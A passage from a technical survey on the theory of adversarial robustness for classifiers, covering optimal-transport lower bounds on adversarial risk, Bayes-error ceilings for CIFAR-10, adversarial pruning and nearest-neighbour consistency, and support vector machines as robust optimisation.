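Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal extend this result to arbitrary distributions with two equally common classes. Pair every class-0 input with a class-1 input, and charge a cost of 1 for each pair more than 2ε apart and 0 for the others. Let C be the lowest average cost of any such pairing, which is an optimal transport cost. Then

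lowest adversarial risk = (1 − C)/2.

In the four-point example, C is 1/2 at ε = 0.5 and 0 at ε = 1.5, so the formula again gives risks of 25% and 50%. With no adversary, C is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

One half of the proof shows that no classifier can have an adversarial risk below (1 − C)/2. Call an input safe if a given classifier labels it correctly wherever the adversary moves it. Two safe inputs from opposite classes must be more than 2ε apart. If a₀ and a₁ are the safe shares of the two classes, then in any pairing a share of at least a₀ + a₁ − 1 of the pairs consists of two safe inputs, so C is at least a₀ + a₁ − 1. This number equals 1 minus twice the classifier's adversarial risk, which gives the bound. The other half uses Kantorovich duality, a continuous counterpart of König's theorem, to construct a classifier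 that attains the bound.

If a pairing and a classifier have equal values, both are therefore optimal. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), Pydi and Jog use this method for specific families of distributions. For two triangular densities, for example, they cut each density into five parts and transport each part of one onto the corresponding part of the other.

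If the classes are not equally common, some inputs of the larger class have no partner in the smaller one. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) treats this case as optimal partial transport. The lowest adversarial risk is then the largest amount of probability in one class that can be paired with an equal amount in the other, where paired inputs are at most 2ε apart.

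### Three or more classes

Allowing a classifier to choose its label at random can lower the best possible adversarial risk when there are three classes, but not when there are two. Suppose three equally likely points, each from a different class, form an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the adversary can move a point by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1. The adversary can move any two of the points to the same place, so a classifier with fixed predictions can protect at most one of the three, and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. But the centre of the triangle is about 1.1 from each corner, so the adversary cannot move all three points to the same place. Wherever two points can be moved to the same place, a probabilistic classifier can choose between their classes with equal probability. Each point then gets the right label at least half the time, and the risk is 1/2. This assumes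 that the adversary must choose its perturbation before the classifier draws its label.

No probabilistic classifier does better than 1/2 here, because its probabilities of classifying two conflicting points correctly add up to at most 1. König's theorem fails for the triangle, since its largest matching has one line but two points are needed to touch all three lines.

Kim and Kwon give a related example with ℓ1 distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates, and a radius of 1. The classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move all three to the origin. The lowest adversarial risk is 2/3. They describe an optimal classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/3 at the origin. They claim that every optimal classifier must do this, but a classifier that always predicts the first class also has a risk of 2/3. The triangle is therefore a better example of the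 need for random predictions.

Their example does show that the lowest adversarial risk can jump. If the third point moves from (−1, 0) to (−1.001, 0), it no longer conflicts with the other two, and the lowest risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Lines between pairs of points don't capture every conflict in this setting. In the ℓ1 example, pairs alone give a bound of 1/2, but the true value is 2/3 because all three points can meet. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore use a conflict hypergraph, in which one edge can join any number of points that the adversary can move to a common place. For each edge, the probabilities of correct answers add up to at most 1. Maximizing the average of these probabilities over all points, subject to the limit on every edge, gives the lowest adversarial risk. Building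 the full hypergraph takes too much computation in practice, so they also compute upper and lower bounds that require less, and use these to measure how far trained classifiers are from the optimum on multiclass benchmarks.

### Bounds for image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the matching bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in the usual numbering) and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They took 2,000 training images from each class, measured the distance between every pair from opposite classes, and matched as many pairs as possible that were no more than twice the radius apart.

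Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound was almost always zero except at a radius of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary with that radius can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes a bound of 50% unavoidable. A bound of zero at a smaller radius means that images from opposite classes were more than two radii apart, so some classifier can withstand every attack on these images within that radius.

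The ℓ2 bounds were more informative. The gap between the bound and the error of an adversarially trained network grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training failed to converge beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, but the radius at which no classifier can beat guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two. The comparison used the same images for the bound and the network, so a shortage of training data does not explain the gap. The true gap may be even larger, because a stronger attack could have found more errors.

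The ℓ∞ zeros are consistent with the higher estimates in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* because the two methods bound different quantities. Bounds based on concentration assume a classifier that already has some standard risk and estimate how much of the data must lie close to its errors, while the matching bound allows a classifier with no errors.

The robustly trained CIFAR-10 network that Frank cites has an adversarial risk of at least 29% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. If the classes as a whole were as far apart as these samples, a better classifier could avoid all of that risk.

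### Can the sample show that the classes are separated?

A finite sample tends to make robust classification look easier than it is. On average, the best classifier for the whole distribution has the same error rate on a sample as on the distribution. The classifier that best fits the sample makes at most as many errors on it. The matching bound, averaged over samples, is therefore never higher than the lowest adversarial risk for the distribution, and it can be much lower.

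The two Gaussian classes from earlier show how large the difference can be. Suppose the means have length 2 and the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. No classifier then has an adversarial risk below 6.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and none does better than guessing at a radius of 2. In a sample of 2,000 points from each class, the closest pair from opposite classes is typically more than 70 apart because of the noise in thousands of coordinates. The matching bound for this sample is therefore zero up to a radius of about 35.

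A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, would be perfectly robust on this sample up to the same radius. It would classify only about 60% of new inputs correctly, compared with 97.7% for the Bayes classifier. Images have far more structure than Gaussian noise, so the effect on them should be weaker, but the matching bound alone cannot show by how much.

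Kim and Kwon study how fast the sample optimum approaches the true one. To avoid the jumps in their three-class example, they replace the fixed radius with a cost that rises smoothly with the distance an input moves. If the dual of the transport problem has a unique optimal solution, the lowest risk on n samples varies around its average by an amount of order 1/√n, and the variation is approximately normal. That average can still differ from the true optimum, so the bias is not removed.

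They also bound the excess adversarial risk of a classifier that is optimal for the sample. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. For 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, this factor is 0.996, so the bound is uninformative. If the images occupied a set of dimension 10, the factor would be about 0.34, again not counting constants.

### Ceilings based on Bayes error

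Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, are far more pessimistic. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verification method proves that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. They put its upper limit for CIFAR-10 at 67.49% for an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. The best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which looks like slow progress towards that limit.

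Their calculation treats the classes as overlapping densities. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, they estimate each density by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every image and adding up the bumps. They then average each density over the perturbation region, which has the same effect as adding random noise to the inputs. An adversary could choose to add random noise, so the Bayes risk of the noisy data is a lower bound on adversarial risk. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two crescents, noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raises the Bayes risk from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, another two-dimensional dataset, it rises from 5.39% to 9.66%.

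Every noisy input within one radius of the boundary between the noisy classes also counts as an error, which lowers the ceiling further. On Moons, the ceiling falls to 85.72%, only slightly above the 84.24% that a certifiably trained network achieved.

This extra step does not give a valid limit for all classifiers, as the two-interval example shows. With noise of up to 0.5, class 0 spreads from −0.5 to 1.5 and class 1 from 1.5 to 4.5. The classes still do not overlap, and the boundary between them is at 1.5. But 12.5% of class-0 inputs now lie between 1 and 1.5, and 6.25% of class-1 inputs lie between 1.5 and 2. The formula counts all of these, 9.4% of all inputs, as errors, although the threshold 1.5 has zero adversarial risk at this radius. This happens because the formula in effect moves each input twice, once for the noise and once for the attack.

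Measured results also cast doubt on the ceiling of 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. Zhang and Sun find that the ceiling falls as the radius grows, so it should be below 67.49% at 8/255. The network that Frank cites has 71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and its accuracy at 2/255 can be no lower. Attacks can miss errors, so 71% is an upper estimate of the network's true robust accuracy. But the ceiling can hold only if the attacks missed so many errors that the true accuracy at 2/255 is at most 67.49%.

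The estimates for CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile:

| Basis of the estimate | ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible, from matching two classes (Bhagoji) | almost every radius below 0.5 | 0% |
| Lowest possible, from concentration | 8/255 | 18.13% |
| Lowest possible, from Bayes error (Zhang and Sun) | 2/255 | 32.51% |
| Trained network cited by Frank, under attack | 8/255 | 29% |

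The assumption that classes overlap is also a problem, because smoothing can create overlap between classes that have none. If we estimated the densities in the two-interval example with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 0.5, we would get a Bayes risk of about 2.9% even with unlimited data, although the true value is zero. In thousands of dimensions, where images are far apart, the estimate depends heavily on the kernel's width.

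Against the objection that real datasets are well separated, Zhang and Sun argue that some uncertainty about the label is inevitable because photography and compression lose information. They also point out that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This shows that people find many of the images ambiguous, but not that nearly identical images occur with different labels, which a high Bayes risk at a small radius would require. They estimate that the ordinary Bayes risk for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 is between 3.1% and 5.2%. But the best networks have a standard risk below 1% on CIFAR-10, so the estimate is too high for the labels in that dataset.

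They also propose a stricter criterion, under which a classifier is robust at an input only if the true labels of the input and everything near it are certain. When two classes are overlapping Gaussians, every input then counts as an error even without an attack, because both classes are possible everywhere. On Moons, their trained network's robust accuracy falls from 84.24% to practically zero under this criterion. They take such drops as a reason to reconsider the definition of robustness.

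Zhang and Sun's follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), instead relaxes the requirement by counting a prediction as robust if at most a share κ of the surrounding region receives a different label. The best classifier under this criterion predicts the most common label around each input, and the ceiling on robust accuracy rises with κ. This guarantee is weaker than low adversarial risk because an adversary who can search the region needs only one point with a different label.

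Neither assumption has been established for images. The classes are separated in the sample, but this can also happen when the underlying classes overlap. The overlap in the density estimates could come from the estimation method, which can produce it even when the classes are separated. The best CIFAR-10 networks have low standard risk, so the unperturbed classes cannot overlap much, but this does not determine how far apart they are.

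### The r-optimal classifier and pruning

If the classes are separated, a good robust classifier only needs to keep its boundary in the gaps between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call the target the r-optimal classifier, where r is the perturbation radius. To define it, they choose one region of inputs for each class so that any two regions are at least 2r apart and an input is as likely as possible to fall in the region of its own class. The r-optimal classifier predicts a class everywhere within r of that class's region. It is the adversarial Bayes classifier, defined by the inputs it protects, and at r = 0 it is the ordinary Bayes classifier. If all the classes are more than 2r apart, the regions can cover all the data and the adversarial risk is zero.

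Adversarial pruning approximates this classifier by removing as few training points as possible so that the remaining points with different labels are more than 2r apart. Any standard non-parametric method, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a decision tree, can then learn from the pruned data. In the four-point example at a radius of 1, pruning removes the point at 1.5, and the nearest-neighbour boundary moves to 2.5. For two classes, finding the smallest set to remove is the matching problem again. With three or more classes it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

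Yang and colleagues tested pruning with r = 0.3 on nine two-class datasets, two of them from Fashion-MNIST and one from MNIST, whose images were reduced to 25 dimensions. They measured the average distance to the closest adversarial example that an attack found. For nearest-neighbour classifiers the attack is exact, because it checks every region where the prediction is constant. Pruning increased this distance by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. Adversarial training, which added attacked copies of the training points, reduced the distance on eight of the nine datasets.

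Pruning the training set brought a modest improvement on images. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7, it increased the distance by 39% for a nearest-neighbour classifier and by 32% for a decision tree, while a defence designed for trees nearly quadrupled the tree's distance. The distance is measured only on test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so it does not reflect any accuracy lost to pruning.

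### Adapting the margin to the data

A single radius can be too large in one part of the input space and too small in another. Suppose we add a second group of class-0 inputs to the two-interval example, so that class 0 occupies [0,1] and [10,11] and class 1 occupies [2,4]. The narrow gap limits the smallest input margin to 0.5. A maximum-margin classifier therefore has a boundary at 1.5, but its other boundary can be anywhere from 4.5 to 9.5 without reducing the smallest margin. The same is true of an r-optimal classifier with r = 0.5. But a boundary at 7 would protect the inputs on both sides of the wide gap up to a radius of 3.

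Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, remove this freedom with the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. It matches the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur, and everywhere else it uses the Bayes prediction from the nearest point where data can occur. Its boundaries therefore run halfway between regions with different Bayes labels, at 1.5 and 7 in the example. It acts as a nonlinear maximum-margin rule that widens the margin in each gap separately, and at one point they call it the "max-margin Bayes optimal classifier".

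They prove that this classifier keeps the full accuracy of the Bayes classifier even when the adversary can move each input to any point closer to the original input than to the region with the opposite Bayes label. No equally accurate classifier can guarantee a strictly larger region around every input. Another classifier can do better for some inputs, but only by doing worse for others. For example, moving the boundary from 7 to 8 protects class 1 against larger attacks but class 0 only against smaller ones.

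Requiring a classifier to keep the full accuracy of the Bayes classifier can also raise its adversarial risk. In the original two-interval example, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier has its threshold at 1.5 for every radius. At ε = 1.2, its adversarial risk is 52.5%, compared with 35% for the r-optimal classifier, which misclassifies some class-1 inputs. Where regions with opposite Bayes labels touch, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier has no margin. It is a useful target for images only if the classes are separated or no loss of accuracy is acceptable.

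A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k closest training points, approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier as the sample size n grows if k also grows without limit but k/n tends to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that k must also grow faster than log n for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier to approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier.

A robust classifier cannot have even small pockets of wrong predictions. Suppose a million one-dimensional training points lie in a region where class 1 has a probability of 90%. A majority vote among 11 neighbours is wrong about 0.03% of the time, which hardly affects standard accuracy. But the region contains about 91,000 separate groups of 11 neighbours, so about 27 of them should have a wrong majority. Each one creates a pocket of wrong predictions into which the adversary can move nearby inputs. The chance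 of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of neighbours, k, so these pockets eventually disappear if k grows faster than log n, where n is the number of training points.

Kernel classifiers give closer training points more weight in the vote. They too approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance, as it does for a Gaussian kernel, and the kernel's width shrinks slowly enough. Some histogram classifiers, which take a vote within fixed cells, do not approach it even though they reach the Bayes classifier's accuracy. These results are for unlimited data. In thousands of dimensions, the nearest training images may be too far away for their labels to be a reliable guide.

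## Support vector machines as robust optimisation

A support vector machine gets its margin by solving an optimisation problem that is equivalent to training against an adversary, whereas nearest-neighbour rules and adversarial pruning get theirs directly from the positions of the training points. The protection this training gives depends on the norm used to limit the adversary and on whether each training point has its own limit or all of them share one.

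### The worst-case hinge loss

A linear classifier with score w·x + b labels an input correctly when y(w·x + b) is positive, where y is −1 or +1. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of length one. An adversary with radius ε can therefore lower y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖*. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), never falls when this quantity falls, so the perturbation that is worst for the score is also worst for the loss:

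worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*).

The formula is exact in any norm, so training a linear classifier against an adversary needs no search for the worst perturbation.

### The perturbation that every training point can withstand

A correctly classified training point withstands every perturbation smaller than y(w·x + b)/‖w‖*, which is its distance from the boundary in the adversary's norm. To make the smallest of these distances as large as possible, we can scale w and b as in the earlier derivation of the hard-margin SVM and then

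minimise ‖w‖* subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point (x, y).

For ℓ2 perturbations, this is the hard-margin SVM. Among all linear classifiers, it is the one that tolerates the largest ℓ2 perturbation of every training point. (Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction when the data are separable.)

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so against an ℓ∞ adversary we should minimise the sum of the absolute weights instead, which is a linear program. Suppose the training set has one point from each class, (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The two problems have different solutions:

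| Penalty | Direction of w | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (ordinary SVM) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under the ℓ2 norm, a small weight on the second coordinate adds almost nothing to the length of w, so that coordinate is worth using. Under the ℓ1 norm, a unit of weight adds the same amount to the length of w on either coordinate, but it separates the points twice as well on the first.

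The difference grows with the number of weak coordinates. If the only two training points are the class means of the earlier Gaussian example, with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the ordinary SVM has an ℓ2 margin of 1.41 but an ℓ∞ margin of only 0.18, while an SVM with an ℓ1 penalty has an ℓ∞ margin of 1. In d dimensions, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d·‖w‖₂, so an ℓ2 margin of m guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of only m/√d.

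### One budget for the sample or one for each point

The soft-margin SVM minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty also corresponds to an adversary, but one with a single budget for the whole sample. The adversary may move the training points in any way as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. If the training set is not linearly separable, then for every w and b

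largest total hinge loss = c‖w‖* + total hinge loss without an attack.

Moving a point by a distance a raises its hinge loss by at most a‖w‖*, so the whole budget c raises the total by at most c‖w‖*. Non-separable data always include a point that the classifier gets wrong, and the adversary can achieve the maximum increase by using the whole budget on that point, because its loss rises in proportion to the move. The standard SVM penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, but this gives the same set of solutions with a different value of c.

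If each training point has its own budget ε, the total becomes

the sum over training points of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*).

The norm is now inside the hinge, so it adds nothing for points that are far enough from the boundary. For example, take three points and a classifier with ‖w‖* = 1:

| y(w·x + b) | Loss without attack | Shared budget of 0.5 | Budget of 0.5 for each point |
|---|---|---|---|
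| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each training point too conservative for random noise, which rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once. With n training points, separate budgets of c allow a total movement of nc. But an adversary who attacks a deployed classifier can perturb every input by up to ε, so separate budgets match adversarial risk better.

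The theorem requires non-separable training data. On separable data, the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss. For example, suppose the training points are −2 and 2, one from each class, and the classifier has w = 1 and b = 0. A shared perturbation budget of 0.5 cannot cause any hinge loss, but the SVM objective still includes a norm penalty of 0.5.

Separate budgets do not single out the maximum-margin hyperplane on separable data either. In the two-interval example with ε = 0.3, every threshold strictly between 1.3 and 1.7 has zero worst-case hinge loss once w is large enough. The range shrinks to the maximum-margin threshold, 1.5, only as ε approaches 0.5.

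The equivalence suggests ways to choose the penalty. Xu and colleagues show that if the total disturbance in the data is unknown but has a known distribution, minimising the expected worst-case loss amounts to setting c to the expected disturbance. They also propose splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measuring the size and direction of the differences. The penalty should reflect whether some features vary more than others. Rescaling all features to equal variance, a common preparation step, does this implicitly.

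However, regularisation alone does not protect against a strong adversary. The soft-margin SVM in the example with weak features failed partly because its objective did not allow for the adversary perturbing each input by the full radius.

### From feature space to input space

Even the largest linear margin can be small, because the distance between the class means limits the robustness of linear classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that if a linear classifier perfectly separates two equally common classes, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the means. The margin of an SVM is the smallest such distance, so it has the same upper bound.

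Their example uses small images with one vertical line in class +1 and one horizontal line in class −1. Suppose the images have 5 × 5 pixels, the lines have brightness 1, and every pixel is 0.01 brighter in class +1 and 0.01 darker in class −1. The class means are 0.1 apart, so no perfectly accurate linear classifier has a margin above 0.05. The best one measures total brightness. But images from opposite classes are at least 2.8 apart, so a nonlinear boundary could withstand perturbations of up to 1.4. Fawzi and colleagues show for 2 × 2 images that a quadratic classifier can recognise the line's orientation, and that a perturbation must then visibly alter the line to change the prediction.

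A kernel SVM obtains a nonlinear boundary by mapping each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a feature space, often with infinitely many dimensions, and finding a maximum-margin hyperplane there. It computes only the kernel k(x, x′), which is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and never Φ(x) itself. The margin is a distance in feature space, but the adversary changes the input. To convert the margin into a distance in input space, we need to know how far a change in the input can move its feature vector.

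For the Gaussian kernel of an RBF SVM, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), expanding the squared distance gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

Suppose Φ(x) is at distance m from the hyperplane. If x′ has a different prediction, Φ(x′) lies on the hyperplane or beyond it, so the two feature vectors are at least m apart. Writing r for ‖x − x′‖, we get 2 − 2exp(−γr²) ≥ m², and therefore

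r ≥ √(−ln(1 − m²/2)/γ).

With m = 0.5 and γ = 1, the bound is √0.134, or about 0.37, so no smaller ℓ2 perturbation can change the prediction. The bound applies to new inputs as well as training points, because m is the absolute score divided by the length of w in feature space, and both can be computed from kernel values.

*A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (Maggioni and Spinelli, 2023) derives the same relation in the opposite direction, from the input radius to the feature-space radius, and extends it to other norms. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can have an ℓ2 length of r√d, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the ℓ2 radius by a factor of √d. In 100 dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of 0.37 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.037.

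For polynomial kernels, unlike the RBF kernel, the bound on how far a perturbation moves the feature vector depends on the input's ℓ2 norm as well as the size of the perturbation. With the quadratic kernel (x·x′)², an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 moves the feature vector by at most 0.21 if the input has norm 1, and by at most 2.01 if it has norm 10. The same feature-space margin therefore guarantees robustness only to much smaller perturbations when the input has a large norm.

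The true input margin can exceed this lower bound, because most points in feature space near Φ(x) do not correspond to any input. For such kernels, the worst input perturbation has no larger effect on the score than the worst feature-space disturbance, and the bound needs only this inequality. Xu and colleagues claim in an appendix that the two effects are exactly equal, but this fails when w = Φ(x). The score w·Φ(x′) then equals k(x, x′), which is largest at x′ = x, so no perturbation of the input can raise it, although a disturbance in feature space can do so by moving along w.

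For some kernels there is no useful conversion. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The feature vectors of n different training points are then perpendicular, so a hyperplane can separate them with a margin of at least 1/√n, whatever their labels. But any change to an input, however small, moves its feature vector by √2. The classifier has memorised the training points and gives the same prediction for every other input.

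### How the bandwidth changes the guarantee

An RBF kernel approaches this memorising kernel as γ grows. Its bandwidth, the distance over which a training point influences the score, is proportional to 1/√γ. For a fixed feature-space margin, multiplying γ by 100 divides the guaranteed input margin by 10. But the feature-space margin also changes with γ, so the effect of γ on a trained classifier is less obvious.

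Consider three training points on the number line, with class −1 at 0 and class +1 at −2 and 2. Boundaries at −1 and 1 would give every point an input margin of 1. The hard-margin RBF SVM gives the following:

| γ | Feature-space margin | Guaranteed input margin | Actual smallest input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

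Feature-space margins for different bandwidths are therefore not comparable. The feature-space margin for γ = 100 is more than twice the one for γ = 0.1, but the input margin is about a sixth as large. At large γ, the score far from all training points equals the offset b, which is positive here because class +1 has more points. The classifier then predicts −1 only within about 1.18/√γ of the class −1 point. This region shrinks as γ grows, even though the nearest class +1 point is 2 away.

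The most robust of these four classifiers is the one with γ = 1, so a smaller γ does not always improve robustness. At γ = 0.1, the boundaries lie at −1.30 and 1.30, too close to the outer points.

The bandwidth alone also sets an upper limit on the guarantee. All RBF feature vectors have length 1 and positive inner products, so any two of them are less than √2 apart. If points from both classes are at least m from the hyperplane on their correct sides, points from opposite classes are at least 2m apart, so m must be below √2/2. The input margin that the formula guarantees for all of them is therefore below 0.54/√γ, however far apart the classes are. The measured robustness of an RBF SVM can be well above this limit.

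### Large samples lead to the Bayes classifier

With enough data and a suitable kernel, a soft-margin SVM approaches the Bayes classifier. The hinge loss makes this possible. If class +1 has probability p at some input, a score s between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + s(1 − 2p).

The loss is lowest at s = 1 if p is above 1/2 and at s = −1 if p is below 1/2, so the best score is the Bayes prediction.

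The kernel must be flexible enough to approximate that score. *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart, 2001) calls a kernel universal if its score functions can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, and proves that the RBF kernel is universal. *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) proves that with a universal kernel the standard risk of the SVM tends to the Bayes risk for every distribution on such a set. The regularisation must weaken as the sample grows, but slowly enough to prevent overfitting. The result fails if the hinge loss weights errors on the two classes differently, because the best score then changes sign at a value of p other than 1/2.

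Xu and colleagues give another proof based on robustness. They pair each test input with a training input of the same class at most a distance c away. As the sample grows, the share of test inputs without a partner tends to zero. A paired test input is a perturbed copy of its partner, so for a linear SVM its hinge loss is at most c‖w‖ higher. The test error is therefore at most

the unpaired share + c‖w‖ + the average hinge loss on the training set.

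For kernel SVMs, the same argument works with distances in feature space. For the classifier to reach the Bayes risk, c has to tend to zero, so the proof relies on robustness to ever smaller perturbations and does not establish robustness at a fixed radius.

Vert and Vert (2005) instead reach the Bayes risk by keeping the regularisation fixed and letting the bandwidth of the RBF kernel tend to zero. The guaranteed input margin, which is at most 0.54/√γ, then also tends to zero, even as the standard risk approaches its optimum.

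Large samples therefore do not by themselves make an SVM robust where the Bayes classifier is fragile. In the example with one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, the bound of Tsipras and colleagues means that an RBF SVM's accuracy under attack must fall to at most about 1% as its standard risk approaches the Bayes risk. (Steinwart's theorem requires bounded inputs, but cutting off the Gaussians far from their centres hardly changes this figure.)

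If the classes are separated, classifiers that approach the Bayes risk can still differ in robustness. In the two-interval example, every threshold between 1 and 2 gives a Bayes classifier, so we cannot use a theorem about standard risk to determine which of them an SVM will approach.

The hard-margin rule depends only on extreme points and does not similarly tend towards the Bayes classifier when classes overlap. With a universal kernel, it has a solution for any set of distinct training points, because such a kernel can separate any two disjoint finite sets. But this solution fits every training label, including those that disagree with the Bayes prediction.

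Suppose inputs are uniform on [0,1] and belong to class +1 with probability 90%, regardless of position. The Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and has an adversarial risk of 10% at every radius. A hard-margin RBF SVM classifies every training point correctly, so an adversary with radius 0.01 can cause an error on any new input within that distance of a training point of the other class. The SVM's adversarial risk is therefore at least 25% on average with 100 training points, 88% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. More data make the SVM less robust because class −1 training points become denser across the whole interval.

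Steinwart proved in 2001 that, for classes separated by a gap, the hard-margin rule with a universal kernel reaches the Bayes risk, and so does the soft-margin SVM, even with constant regularisation. Polynomial kernels of fixed degree can fail badly even on these noise-free problems.

### Training for the best robust rule

Several newer methods put separate budgets directly into SVM training. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, limit the size of w and minimise the average of

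max(0, 2 − y(w·x + b)/ζ),

where ζ is an upper limit on how much a permitted perturbation can change the score. For a linear classifier with ζ = ε‖w‖*, this is the worst-case hinge loss with w rescaled so that ε‖w‖* = 1. The loss is at least 1 whenever an attack can succeed, so its average is an upper bound on the adversarial error rate in the sample. Bertolace and colleagues add terms that shrink like 1/√n to cover new inputs. The main term is also proportional to 1/ε, because the loss becomes steeper at small radii, so halving the radius takes about four times as many samples to keep that term fixed.

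Their method trains linear classifiers by solving a linear program and kernel classifiers by solving a second-order cone program, which is also a tractable convex problem. It needs no adversarial examples during training. They report results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparable to those of established methods.

Maggioni and Spinelli build a robust kernel SVM from the feature-space radius. Its score is a sum of kernel terms, one for each training point, with coefficients uⱼ. For the RBF kernel, they require each point's score to exceed the usual limit by the radius times the sum of all |uⱼ|. This is stricter than protection against every input perturbation, although they present the two as equivalent. A perturbation in feature space can change the score by at most the radius times the length of the weight vector w, and that length can be much smaller than the sum of all |uⱼ|. With 100 training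 points far apart and equal coefficients, the sum is ten times the length of w. A solution that meets the requirement is robust, but the method may reject other robust classifiers.

Even minimising the exact worst-case hinge loss can give a linear classifier that does not minimise adversarial risk. In the two-interval example with ε = 0.6, the lowest adversarial risk is 5%, at the threshold 1.6. With unlimited data, the worst-case hinge loss is lowest at a threshold of 1.567, where the adversarial risk is 5.8%. The two differ because adversarial risk counts errors, while the hinge loss also depends on how far each point is on the wrong side of the threshold. Some class-0 inputs remain vulnerable to attack because protecting them would increase the hinge loss on class 1 by more than it would reduce the loss on class 0.

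A second step, which Maggioni and Spinelli adapt from earlier work on linear SVMs, can correct this kind of error. After the convex problem has fixed the boundary's direction, they shift it parallel to itself to minimise the number of training points that fail the robust condition. In the example, this search would find 1.6 if it used the exact linear condition. The second step cannot correct a wrong direction.

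Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, optimises the direction as well. The paper cites a proof by Bao and colleagues that no convex loss reliably leads to the linear classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, except when the data satisfy a separation condition. This differs from Frank's result on convex losses, which allows the score to be any function and not just a linear one. Dohmatob scales the weights so that ‖w‖* = 1. An attack then succeeds exactly when y(w·x) is at most ε, so the adversarial loss is a step from 1 to 0 at ε. (A constant feature can take the place of b.)

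Dohmatob replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped curve of width h and makes h smaller as the sample grows. A wide curve is easy to minimise but blurs the difference between protected and exposed inputs. A narrow one matches the adversarial risk closely but makes the optimisation harder. If each class has a density and h shrinks fast enough, the adversarial risk exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a constant times

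√(d·log n / n),

with high probability, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate for linear classification without an adversary, and it holds for every radius and every norm. For 20 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the expression is about 0.14, ignoring the constant.

In simulations with two Gaussian classes in 20 dimensions, the adversarial risk approached the known optimum as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000. In a two-dimensional test where one feature was ten times as noisy as the other, the risk reached the optimum with the shrinking width but not with a fixed width of h = 1.
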